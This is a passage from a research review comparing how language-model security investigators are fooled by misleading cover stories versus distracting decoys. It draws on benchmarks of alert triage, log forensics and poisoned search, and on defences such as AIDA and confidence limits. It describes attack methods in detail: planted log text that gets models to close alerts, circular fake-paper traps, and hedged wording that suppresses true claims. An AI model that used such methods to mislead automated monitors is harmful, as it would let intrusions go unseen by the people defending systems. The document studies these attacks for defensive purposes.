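Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, the two designs that review their decisions, both performed worse after the review. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 errors and making 79 correct decisions wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 errors and making 132 correct decisions wrong. Both designs had an F1 score of about 0.67 before the review. Afterwards, Self-Refine scored 0.55 and Chain-of-Verification 0.37.

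Self-Refine made the model more suspicious and raised its false alarms from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification made it less suspicious and reduced the number of attacks it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had retrieved no new record during the review and was only rereading evidence it already had.

Separate investigations were more useful than rereading. The best single design caught 134 of the 225 attacks, and all five designs agreed on only 32, but 199 were escalated by at least one. A company that escalated an alert whenever any design did so would have caught 88 per cent of the attacks, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms. A majority vote loses some of this benefit because it overrules a lone investigation that has found the record revealing the attack.

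### Finding evidence and using it

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a longer task in *APTInvestBench*. They simulated 56 intrusions based on published reports on hacking groups and placed them among 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07 per cent of which belonged to the attacks. They then made 370 cases from the intrusions by removing some of the logs in different ways. The main tests used ten of the intrusions and 11 models.

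Each model began with three unverified leads, one from the intrusion and two from ordinary activity, and was not told which was which. It then searched the logs and wrote a report, citing records for every step it attributed to the attacker.

Wang and colleagues defined in advance which combinations of records would be enough to establish each of the attacker's actions. For instance, one record might show that process 412 created a file, and another that process 412 was the web server. An investigator needs both to say that the web server created the file. Using these definitions, the researchers could check separately whether a model's searches had returned sufficient evidence and whether its report cited that evidence.

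On average, the models' searches returned enough evidence for 44.3 per cent of the actions that could be established from the available logs, and their reports cited that evidence for 25.0 per cent. The table gives the results for nine of the models. The last column counts the cited records that came from ordinary activity.

| Model | Evidence found | Evidence cited | Background records cited |
|---|---|---|---|
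| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 48.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 42.1% | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 41.4% | 163 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.5% | 29.9% | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.6% | 27.7% | 250 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 46.8% | 30.2% | 207 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 45.7% | 30.6% | 203 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 29.1% | 9.7% | 211 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 18.3% | 4.3% | 143 |

Searching beyond the three leads helped the models find evidence. When all the logs were available, following only those leads returned sufficient evidence for 16.4 per cent of the actions. MiniMax-M3 raised this to 59.0 per cent by searching on its own, and GPT-6 Astra raised it to 80.3 per cent.

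The models then left much of that evidence out of their reports. In one run, MiniMax-M3's twelfth search returned 22 records that established five of the attacker's actions, including the delivery of the first malicious file, but its report did not cite sufficient evidence for any of them. The report also claimed, without support from the records, that a command someone had typed on a local machine was an attack on a server.

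The scoring may make the gap look wider than it is. A search counts as successful even if it returned only a shortened preview of a record, and a model may have interpreted a record correctly but omitted it as too minor to cite. But in 80 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's omissions, its report cited none of the relevant records.

Models had particular trouble with evidence that has to be combined. When a single record could establish an action, the 11 models' searches returned it 60 per cent of the time and their reports cited it 43 per cent of the time. When two complementary records were necessary, the figures fell to 28 and 12 per cent. The number of records can't fully explain the drop, because every model found the four records that one action required. The drop is still a bad sign for resisting deception, since exposing a cover story usually means comparing the claim with another record that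 contradicts it.

Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, found a related weakness in models that had far less material to search. They gave models saved logs from an AI agent that handled simulated bank payments, and asked which earlier record the agent had cited as the source of a detail such as an account number. In one condition, they withheld the table that linked the agent's citation labels to the records. Anthropic's Sonnet correctly located every occurrence of the details. In 28 cases, nobody could identify the cited record without the table, and the right response was to say so, but Sonnet named a record in 26 of them.

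It was right in 22 of those 26, because the obvious guess is usually correct when nobody is trying to deceive the reader. An intruder who can write some of the records may be able to make the obvious guess wrong. A score that counts only correct answers would not show this weakness.

### When models stop

Some models are thorough in their use of tools. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident investigation in cloud systems, reports that an agent built on a leading model used every expected tool in every investigation. According to the paper, such agents differ in whether they draw useful findings from the tools' output.

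Others stop long before they have to, and a bigger budget does little for a model that has already reached a conclusion. When Wang and colleagues raised the MiniMax models' output limit from 50,000 tokens to a million, MiniMax-M3's median output rose from 26,000 tokens to 27,000, and MiniMax-M2's fell slightly. In an evaluation that *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* cites, doubling a defensive agent's spending limit changed its score by less than a point and increased its tool calls by only a tenth.

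*DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites a test in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered too early in 76.5 per cent of runs. It also cites evidence that some models stop after a certain number of turns without checking whether they have found the decisive fact.

Small models can have the opposite problem and never reach a verdict. *HESP* (2026) examines alert triage with models that a company can run on its own machines. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, selected another check at every one of 3,389 decision points, even when a running tally put the probability of one answer above 0.999 and there were no checks left according to the prompt. Larger models reached verdicts, but without the tally, Qwen2.5 32B dismissed 25 per cent of the incidents that needed action and Qwen2.5 72B dismissed 37 per cent.

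A fixed checklist can do better than a model that decides when to stop. *PRIME* (2026) compares the two on tasks where the evidence for each condition could be in any of three places. With a tight budget, letting the model choose where to look gave better results. With twice the minimum budget, checking the places in a fixed order scored 58.5, while the model scored 48.8 because it stopped early. Completing the checks it had skipped would have raised its score to 59.2.

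### What search tools added in Canale's test

Canale's comparison of triage with and without search tools seems more favourable to thorough investigation. As the previous section described, analysts received more of the attacks when the model had tools, but also more false alarms. Of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected, Gemini 4 left 9 without an open alert when it had tools and 12 when it did not.

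Closing fewer alerts will also let some more attacks reach analysts, even if the searches turn up nothing useful. If Canale had reopened a random fifth of the alerts that Gemini 4 closed without tools, false alarms would have risen from 3.3 to about 9 a day, as they did with tools. At least 40 per cent of the attacks would then have reached analysts, compared with 41 per cent with tools. For flash-lite, reopening enough alerts at random to produce as many false alarms as the tools did would have let at least 42 per cent of the attacks through to analysts, compared with 47 per cent with tools. The figures for random reopening are minimums because an attack with several closed alerts needs only one of them reopened.

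With tools, Gemini 4 made fewer calls and judged only 46 of the 59 alerts that showed part of an attack. It closed 18 of these, or 39 per cent, compared with 36 per cent without tools. Some of the attacks it appeared to keep from being dismissed may have stayed open because it never judged their alerts.

Canale also got the same 41 per cent without search tools, and with only 2 false alarms a day, by sending rare and severe warnings straight to analysts and letting Gemini 4 judge the rest. The results show that a higher share of attacks caught is weak evidence of better investigation. However, they come from a single simulated period, and the difference between 9 and 12 lost attacks is small, so searching may still be useful.

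Canale's cover-story results come from models without search tools, so they can't show whether searching would have exposed the stories.

### Trying to refute an explanation

Searches differ in what they could reveal. In the stolen-files example, looking for more log entries about the backup fault might only turn up more planted evidence, but checking the company's schedule could prove the explanation wrong.

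None of these experiments separated the number of searches from their aim, and neither benchmark included planted evidence. The effect on each kind of deception therefore has to be worked out from simple assumptions.

Suppose first that the deception is misleading, and that 2 of the 50 relevant records contradict the false story. An investigator that opened records at random would have a 19 per cent chance of finding a contradiction within five records, 36 per cent within ten and 76 per cent within twenty-five. One that worked out what must exist if the story is true, and looked for it, might need only one search. One that looked only where the story predicts support could open dozens of records without finding either contradiction, and would grow more confident as it went. *DoGBench* cites studies in which models tended to seek examples that would confirm their first hypothesis, as this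 last investigator does.

Even a well-aimed search helps only if the model interprets the result correctly. A cover story often fails because something is missing, such as a support ticket or a scheduled maintenance job. In the backup example, finding no such job in the schedule is about 20 times as likely if the story is false as if it is true. A model that treats every empty search as reassuring would mistake this evidence against the story for a sign that nothing is wrong.

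Models can handle missing records better than GPT-4.1 did. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had only network logs, and its searches for activity on the machines themselves returned nothing. It did not invent that activity, and it listed possible data theft as a hypothesis. Its instructions had warned that an empty search does not disprove a lead.

Ambiguity-increasing deception makes the number of searches matter more. An example is a case where the investigator must rule out every false explanation to reach the truth, and each search aimed at a false explanation has a 50% chance of ruling it out.

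| Well-aimed searches | Chance of eliminating one false explanation | Chance of eliminating five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 0% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 62% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 99% |

A few well-aimed searches are nearly enough against one false story, and more searches add little. Against five false stories, an investigator with ten searches, the most allowed in any single investigation by Tsegai and colleagues, would still fail more than a third of the time. It would also have to keep searching after its first success instead of stopping early.

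The two false leads in Wang and colleagues' cases are the closest either benchmark comes to this situation. GPT-6 Astra did well, citing no background records in any of its 47 reports, whereas most of the other models cited dozens or hundreds. But those leads were ordinary activity that happened to look suspicious. An intruder would design false leads to fit the case, and might make several of them agree with the same genuine records.

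False leads could also make a model dismiss an alert, whereas military planners would expect ambiguity to paralyse or exhaust an investigator. Many decoys lead nowhere, so following them produces empty searches. GPT-4.1 under ReAct seldom escalated an attack after two empty results, and a model that behaves the same way would dismiss the alert. More searching might not make it more likely to admit that it doesn't know, either. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* cites a study in which extra searching made models worse at declining questions that had no answer.

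## Have the two kinds been compared on the same models?

The experiments described so far used different models, tasks and scoring. Wan and colleagues showed that false evidence can mislead GPT-5, and Golinelli and colleagues showed that decoys can delay GPT-OSS 120B, but these results don't show which kind of deception works better. Finding out requires testing the same models against both.

The closest comparison is a study from Imperial College London that does not involve security. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 11,000 tasks in which language models searched for information and received partly false results. The planted material supported a false answer in some tasks and led the model into a circle of invented academic papers in others.

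### Poisoned results and circular references

Zhan and colleagues used a program to alter each model's search results before the model received them. Each model could make up to ten tool calls per task and had no other source to consult. Gemini 2.5 models wrote the planted material so that no tested model would read its own writing.

One set of tasks was fact-checking. The researchers took 150 claims from an existing collection and had the models judge each one. A search returned ten passages, and one, three or five of them were false. The model could call the claim true, call it false, or abstain. The researchers scored the answers with a drift rate:

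drift rate = wrong verdicts ÷ (wrong verdicts + right verdicts)

The drift rate excludes abstentions. If a model got 30 of 100 claims wrong, got 30 right and abstained on 40, its drift rate would be 50 per cent, although it gave a wrong verdict on only 30 per cent of the claims.

The other tasks were literature reviews. A model might have to find the most influential papers on Adam, a standard method for training neural networks. It searched a fixed copy of 9,878 genuine papers, to which Zhan and colleagues had added fakes. Each fake cited other fakes, and after two, three or five steps the references led back to the start. The researchers used two measures:

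trap entry = share of tasks in which the model opened at least one fake paper

budget waste = visits to fake papers ÷ visits to all papers

Budget waste is the share of a model's retrieval calls that went to fakes, based on the calls it made, not the ten it was allowed. Among the older models' runs that entered a trap, the average run made 3.8 retrieval calls, 2.0 of them to fakes. Budget waste in these runs was about 55 per cent, although on average only two of the ten allowed calls went to fakes.

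### What misled the models

Zhan and colleagues first tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. With no planted passages, these models gave wrong verdicts about 8 per cent of the time. One false passage in ten raised the average drift rate to 40 per cent, three raised it to 56 per cent, and five only slightly further, to 58 per cent.

The tone of the false passages also affected the drift rate, which was 55 per cent for the flat style of a news agency, 42 per cent for a formal style full of citations and statistics, and 37 per cent for vague, gossipy passages. Zhan and colleagues had expected the formal style to work best. The flat style's success is a problem for log analysis, because ordinary log entries are already flat and factual, and an intruder who imitates them is using the most persuasive of the three styles.

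A separate experiment varied only how confidently a claim was worded, for example "results suggest" or "results prove". The models wrongly rejected 14.5 per cent of hedged true claims and 6.8 per cent of confident ones. Wording made little difference on false claims, with error rates of 43.1 per cent for hedged claims and 45.7 per cent for confident ones. Zhan and colleagues call the higher rejection rate for hedged true claims the punishment of honesty, and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it.

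The effect is based on very few errors. The percentages fit about 10 errors in 69 judgements for the hedged claims and 5 in 73 for the confident ones, a gap that would appear by chance roughly one time in seven. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 made eight of the ten errors on hedged claims. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did equally badly with both wordings, and GPT-4o made no errors with either. If the effect is real, it could help an intruder's cover story, because detection software often hedges its warnings ("possible password guessing") and the intruder can state a false reason flatly. But an intruder can rarely reword a genuine record, so the suppression that Zhan and colleagues describe would be hard to carry out in a log.

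They then repeated the main tests on five newer models, with about 100 tasks of each type per model. Half the search results were false in the fact-checking tasks, and the fake papers formed circles of three steps.

| Model | Drift rate | Trap entry | Budget waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
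| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% | 31.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% | 52.8% |

Newer models have superseded these, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current investigator would do. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro, and Wang and colleagues' investigation benchmark included GPT-6 Astra.

According to Zhan and colleagues, the newer models resist false claims better than the older ones, with an average drift rate of 42.5 per cent compared with 58.4, but fall into traps as often. The claim about traps holds only if Llama 3 is left out, which raises the older models' average entry rate from about 59 per cent to 72.7, the same as the newer models' average. Individual developers' results changed more, with the entry rate falling from 94.6 per cent to 51.1 for OpenAI's model and rising from 25.3 to 58.0 for Anthropic's.

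### Models that hardly used their tools

It is reasonable to leave Llama 3 out because it rarely opened papers, so it had few chances to open a fake one. It entered traps in only 5.6 per cent of tasks, by far the lowest rate. Zhan and colleagues counted a model as engaged with a task if it opened at least one paper and followed at least one reference. Llama 3 did so in 8 of 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. In a typical run it read the list of search results, accepted it, and answered.

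| Model | Drift rate, half of results false | Trap entry, all runs | Trap entry, engaged runs | Trap entry, crude fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 87.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% | 99.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% | 95.6% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 47.0% |

Zhan and colleagues also ran Llama 3 with Reflexion, a method in which the model criticises its own attempt and tries again. With Reflexion, the model engaged in 11.4 per cent of runs and its overall entry rate rose to 10.0 per cent, so by the overall rate it had become more vulnerable. Among engaged runs, however, entry fell from 87.5 to 68.6 per cent. Zhan and colleagues regard this fall as a real improvement, but the evidence is weak because the 87.5 per cent figure is based on only eight runs.

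Counting only engaged runs can also overstate how susceptible a cautious model is. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that the original Adam paper was missing from the search results and sensibly relied on its memory instead of following the fakes. A run like that is left out of the count if the model follows no references. Claude's real susceptibility is probably between 25 and 51 per cent.

Neither escape would help much in a security investigation. A model may have seen a famous paper in training, but it can't have been trained on what happened on a company's servers last night. A triage model that dismisses an alert after one search won't waste its budget on false leads, but it will miss attacks.

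### Is there a trade-off?

The tables in Zhan and colleagues' paper don't support the claim in its abstract that "resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other". If it were true, a company that trained its investigator to resist false stories would also be making it easier to distract.

Among the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the two lowest drift rates and the two lowest entry rates. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest drift rate and, excluding Llama 3, the lowest entry rate. Qwen2.5 was worst on both. Excluding Llama 3, there are 16 pairs of models within the two groups. In 11 of them, the model that drifted less also had the lower entry rate, whereas under a trade-off it would usually have the higher one.

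Nine models are too few to establish that the two kinds of resistance are positively correlated, but there is no sign of a general trade-off between them. Some of the differences between models are also small. For example, GPT-5.2's entry rate is 7 points below Claude Sonnet 4.6's, a gap that chance could easily produce with about 100 runs each.

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhan and colleagues make a different claim, that the two weaknesses are independent. Their main evidence comes from a simple classifier, which they trained to predict which attempts of one type would succeed and then tested on attempts of the other type. It used features such as how authoritative the planted text sounded. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The classifier scored 0.55 when trained on poisoned results and tested on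 traps, and 0.58 in the other direction.

Those scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, which fits independence better than a trade-off. If the features that helped one kind of deception had hindered the other, the scores would have fallen below 0.5. A modest link is still possible, because the margins of error reach 0.67 for the first score and 0.62 for the second, and Zhan and colleagues had decided that a score above 0.6 would indicate a shared weakness.

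The test also checks only whether the same features of an attempt predict success in both settings, which is narrower than what a company choosing a model needs to know. A model could resist both deceptions well for unrelated reasons, and the classifier would still score 0.5.

The paper does support the weaker conclusion that a respectable score on false claims doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid traps. Qwen 3.5 was in the middle of its group for drift but opened a fake paper in 99 per cent of tasks. A model therefore needs to be tested on both.

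### How well the two tests match the two kinds

The poisoned search results closely match misleading deception. All the false passages supported one wrong answer, and the attack succeeded when the model gave that answer. In one example, a planted passage written in news style led GPT-4o to judge, with high confidence, that a false claim about New Zealand's abortion law was true. However, the drift rate doesn't measure confidence, so a hesitant wrong verdict counts the same as a certain one. The attacker was also stronger than most intruders, who can write into some log fields but seldom control half of what a search returns. The results for one false passage in ten are probably more relevant to most intruders.

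The circles of fake papers are a much worse match for ambiguity-increasing deception, because a model reviewing the literature on Adam had no competing explanations to choose from and no verdict to postpone. They resemble this kind of deception only in wasting the model's effort, which makes them closer to the decoys that defenders plant for attackers.

The models almost never wasted effort by collapsing "into infinite loops", as the paper's abstract describes them doing. Of 2,308 runs by the older models, 41.5 per cent never opened a fake paper, 27.0 per cent opened one but didn't return to it, 30.6 per cent returned to a fake once, and 0.9 per cent returned twice or more.

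Many of the models that entered a trap were misled by it. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 listed an invented survey of Adam among the key papers in the field, and Qwen2.5 repeated the false claim that it had 450 citations. Credibility mattered, although Zhan and colleagues argue that the traps work whatever the model believes. In their results, models entered 55.4 per cent of the time when the fakes appeared to come from leading journals and conferences, and 26.4 per cent when the venues were obviously invented. So both tests partly measured how readily a model trusts what it finds, which may be why the same models tended to do well on both.

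The study also doesn't measure indecision, which is what ambiguity-increasing deception is meant to cause. A model that couldn't decide whether a claim was true would abstain, and the drift rate leaves abstentions out. Suppose the false passages made a model abstain on 60 claims out of 100, and it got 10 of the rest wrong and 30 right. Its drift rate would be only 25 per cent, although a deceiver who wanted delay would have succeeded on 60 claims. Zhan and colleagues' tables don't give the abstention rates or the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers, which are needed to calculate the entropy.

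### Why drift and entry can't be ranked

Every newer model in the table has a higher entry rate than drift rate, but the two rates measure different things, so this doesn't show that models resist misleading deception better than distraction. Drift means a wrong verdict, which is a failure of the whole task. A model counts as entering when it opens a fake paper, and it may still recognise the fake and write a good review. In Golinelli and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded just as often when it visited a decoy as when it didn't.

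Entry also has more chances to occur, because a model gives one verdict per claim but may come across several fakes during a review. If it had a 20 per cent chance of opening each fake and came across four, it would open at least one in 59 per cent of tasks. The rates also have different baselines. Without an attack, models still get some claims wrong, but the entry rate is always zero because there are no fake papers to open.

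The biggest problem is that there is no common scale for the strength of the two deceptions. GPT-4o entered traps in 96.7 per cent of tasks when the fakes were convincing, far above its drift rate of 58.0 per cent, but in 52.4 per cent when they were crude, which is below its drift rate. The same reversal is possible for all the older models except Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose entry rates were below their drift rates even with convincing fakes. An experimenter could therefore make either deception look more dangerous by choosing how good the fakes are and how many false passages to plant.

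To rank the two kinds of deception, an experimenter would have to set the same limits on the deceiver for both, such as the number of records it may plant, and score both by the same outcome. Zhan and colleagues' fact-checking task could be adapted for this. If each question had four possible answers, five planted passages could all support one wrong answer to mislead the model, or be spread across all three wrong answers to increase ambiguity. The experimenter would then count wrong answers, abstentions and searches under each kind of deception.

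### Near misses on security evidence

We found no experiment that plants both kinds of deception in the same security cases and compares the results, though one may exist. Breitinger and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that no existing test measures whether an attack embedded in evidence still affects the forensic conclusion, let alone compares different kinds of attack. Canale's attacker used only misleading deception, in the form of cover stories, and Tsegai and colleagues planted no deceptive evidence. A few studies come close to such a comparison.

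Golinelli and colleagues tested 14 traps, sorted into five families, on the same models and scored each trap by whether the model solved the task. One family, false validation, resembles misleading deception because it makes a wrong result look confirmed. Two others waste the model's effort. Exploration bait offers a tempting file or page, and time sinks suggest pointless extra checks.

For GPT-OSS 120B, the most vulnerable model, exploration bait did more damage than false validation, while time sinks did hardly any. Whether a trap misled or distracted was therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it would do. One trap could also both mislead and distract. The fake error page, a false-validation trap that had only slowed Gemma, added 42 turns to DeepSeek's work on a different site and reduced its successes there from five out of five to two.

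The three models also ranked in the same order for every family, with GPT-OSS the most affected, then DeepSeek, then Gemma. This is further evidence against a trade-off, although three models is a very small sample. The comparison probably understates the danger of false validation, because the models could find out that an answer was wrong, whereas an investigator could not. Golinelli and colleagues activated one trap at a time, so no model had to choose between several false explanations.

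*HunterAgent* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real security logs to compare forged records with missing ones. In its system, a language model proposes how the steps of an attack connect, and a conventional program checks each proposal against the surviving records. If too much of the account is guesswork, the system stops and reports that the evidence is insufficient. The table shows three of the conditions tested with GPT-4o.

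| Condition | Proposed links that were correct | True links found | Investigations stopped for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test, 30% of log records suppressed | 90.4% | 81.5% | 15.3% |
| Forged network records added | 81.7% | 80.4% | 17.1% |
| 30% of records of new processes dropped | 84.5% | 65.7% | 41.0% |

Forged records made the system's conclusions less accurate but hardly increased how often it stopped. Missing records made it stop much more often, and it found fewer of the true links. Military theory predicts roughly this contrast between a target that is confidently wrong and one that can't decide. The contrast is visible only because Zhao and colleagues counted the stopped investigations, which a measure like the drift rate would have left out.

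The resemblance is only partial. Deleting records creates doubt without supplying a false explanation, and the amounts aren't comparable, since the forgeries came to 5 per cent of a machine's network records for the day. The system was also designed to stop when uncertain, which many investigators are not. Some of the paper's headline figures are inconsistent by a point or two, so only the large differences in the table deserve much weight.

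Liu and colleagues come closest to testing how well different models cope with distraction in security logs. They prepared 23 sets of logs in three versions: one with only the core evidence of the attack, one with added harmless or distracting activity, and one with a broader selection from the original logs. For attacks of two to five steps, GPT-5.5 found evidence of every step in the first version, 92 per cent of steps in the second and 83 per cent in the third. Qwen3 32B also found evidence of every step in the first version, but 90 per cent in the second and 43 per cent in the third. Models that do equally well on the core evidence alone can therefore differ greatly when they have more to search. However, the extra records were ordinary activity that nobody had chosen to suggest a different culprit.

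## Which defences help against each kind, and do they conflict?

Researchers have tested several defences against false stories and ordinary mistakes. None of those tests included planted evidence for several competing explanations, so we mostly have to infer how each defence would affect ambiguity-increasing deception.

### An explanation, a challenge and a judge

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after finding that GPT-4.1 dismissed attacks when its searches found nothing and often made its decisions worse by reviewing them. AIDA divides the work among three agents that run on the same model. The Strategist chooses searches, which a conventional program runs and records in a ledger that no agent can overwrite. The Strategist then has to commit to a verdict, citing its evidence and stating its confidence. The Adversary sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning,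 and can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that something important is missing. The Judge then decides the case or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds with five searches each.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs positive evidence of a harmless cause or a search thorough enough to justify closing the case. A search that finds nothing counts as a gap in the evidence and doesn't by itself support a dismissal.

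On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent), while the best of the five simpler designs missed 91 (40.4 per cent). AIDA sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, and the simpler designs sent between 8.5 and 14.0 per cent. Most of that increase was unavoidable, because attack alerts made up 18.0 per cent of the sample. Only about 12 of the 230 escalated alerts were false alarms. Real attacks are much rarer, however, and at the same false-alarm rate a company with 10,000 harmless alerts a day would get about 117 false alarms.

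In one case, an alert reported a successful sign-in to an employee's mail account. The Strategist found seven successful sign-ins from one internal address within three minutes, judged this too fast for a person, and called it an attack with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary replied that the ledger showed no failed sign-ins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. The Judge agreed and closed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

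The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time dismissing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist had wanted to dismiss, which is the correction needed against a cover story. The Adversary's argument would also have fitted an intruder who was already inside the network and had the right password, since that intruder would have caused no failed sign-ins either.

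Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with some of the roles removed, on 300 alerts that included 54 from the attack.

| Agents used | Attack alerts missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system, so the large fall in missed attacks seems to come mainly from how the Strategist investigates, including its instructions about empty searches. In the main test, AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, and it always found at least one record before deciding an attack alert. The Adversary and the Judge mostly removed false alarms, but the differences are small, and only the benefit of giving the Judge the final say is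 statistically clear.

AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts on a second recording with different attacks. For the alert it missed, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, found only the original alert, and proposed dismissing it. The other two agents accepted the proposal.

A cover story could exploit the same weakness, because the Adversary can't run searches. If the ledger contains only the intruder's version of events, the Adversary has no evidence to contradict it. It can prompt another round by objecting that a record is missing, but with GPT-4.1 the Judge settled all 1,247 cases in the first round. AIDA should therefore help against misleading deception when the Strategist has already found a contradicting record, or when the Adversary requests one. Tsegai and colleagues did not test AIDA on planted evidence.

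### Limits on what the model may close

The model in Canale's complete system is as easy to fool as in the basic version, but it has fewer chances to do harm. Conventional software first scores the risk of each alert. Rare, severe warnings and alerts with a risk of 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model judges the rest and can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9, up from 0.7.

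Over three simulated periods, the software detected 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and only 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and kept at least one alert open for each of the 25 attacks.

Canale then tested the cover-story attacker on seven of the exposed attacks. The attacker wrote a story into every field it controlled and could revise it over four rounds. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but it hid none of the seven attacks, because each had another alert that the attacker could not reach. The software passes part of the risk from one account or machine to others connected with it, so a single attack raises alerts in several places, and a false story about one alert doesn't explain the others.

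Seven targets are too few to establish that the system is safe, because an attacker who succeeded a third of the time would still fail all seven times in about 6 per cent of such tests. Gemini 4 also closed an eighth case with no planted text when Canale had it judge the case again.

The two thresholds alone give only partial protection. In Canale's earlier test, which used them without the rest of the system, they reduced the share of cases closed because of cover stories from 56 to 30 per cent for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, and from 17 to 8 per cent for Gemini 4. One of Canale's small models gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, so it always met the confidence threshold. When it replaced Gemini 4, it left 15 of the 25 exposed attacks without an open alert.

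On three new periods that Canale generated after fixing the design, the system kept 57 per cent of the attacks in front of analysts, slightly below the earlier 61 per cent. Gemini 4 left four attacks with no open alert, two of them of types that Canale had held back when tuning the detection rules. The bigger problem with those types is that the software often fails to detect them at all, so the intruder doesn't need to deceive the investigator. In the first three periods, it detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types it was tuned for but only 14 of 81 of the others.

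Canale's limits work mainly against misleading deception. They keep the attack visible when the deception increases ambiguity, but they don't help the analysts choose among the explanations.

### Asking why someone wrote the evidence

Wan and colleagues designed Deceptive Intent Shielding for evidence that is hard to disprove. One model reads each item and describes what its writer seems to want the reader to believe and how the writer tries to persuade them, for example by quoting selectively. The system puts this description above the evidence as a warning, and a second model then rates the claim on their five-point scale of belief. The average ratings for the hard false claims were as follows.

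| Model rating the claim | No evidence | False evidence | Warning from GPT-4.1 | Warning from GPT-5 | Warning from Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 3.91 | 2.81 | 3.37 | 3.51 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 3.85 | 2.99 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| Qwen-Turbo, reasoning | 2.03 | 4.05 | 2.71 | 3.36 | 3.45 |

GPT-4.1's warnings worked best, undoing 56 to 67 per cent of the increase in belief. But GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, and a company can't count on using the same model as the intruder. Warnings from the other two models undid only 20 to 35 per cent, and average belief stayed above the midpoint of 3 in every case.

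Honest people also want to persuade, so wanting to persuade is not a sign of lying. GPT-5 recognised about 99 per cent of the fabricated items as supporting the claim, but honest evidence for a true claim would support it too. We can't tell from these ratings whether the warnings would make a model doubt genuine evidence just as much, because the ratings cover only false claims. In a security log, every engineer who types a justification for emergency access wants the access to look acceptable. If a model warned about all such justifications, its warnings would not help the investigator tell an engineer from an intruder.

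With a warning, the models' ratings for hard claims were between 2.7 and 3.6, close to the midpoint. The warnings moved the models from confident error towards doubt, the result Daniel and Herbig expect when an attempt to mislead fails. This doubt may be enough to keep an alert open, but not to identify a culprit.

Reasoning about intent might help more against ambiguity-increasing deception if a model applied it to all the evidence together. One item that incriminates an employee is unremarkable, but several items that each suggest a different innocent explanation for the same theft might lead an investigator to ask who benefits from the confusion. Wan and colleagues' method gave a separate warning for each item, and all the items supported the same false claim.

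### Asking who could have written it

An investigator can often establish who was able to write a log field even when the writer's intentions are unclear. Manivannan and Alharthi distinguish the fields that a cloud provider fills in from those that a client supplies. They recommend that software shorten the client's text, mark it clearly as data, and keep it away from the code that links records. They have built only part of this scheme, so they haven't measured how much it would help. Marking the text as data may do little against false claims, since Canale's cover stories worked despite a similar instruction.

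Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured how models treat claims of this kind when looking for flaws in code. A conventional program listed the risky operations in each piece of code and the safety checks that protected them. The researchers gave models true and false versions of these notes. A false assurance listed a missing check as present and cited a line number for it. A false alarm listed an existing check as missing. The models could detect either one by reading the code.

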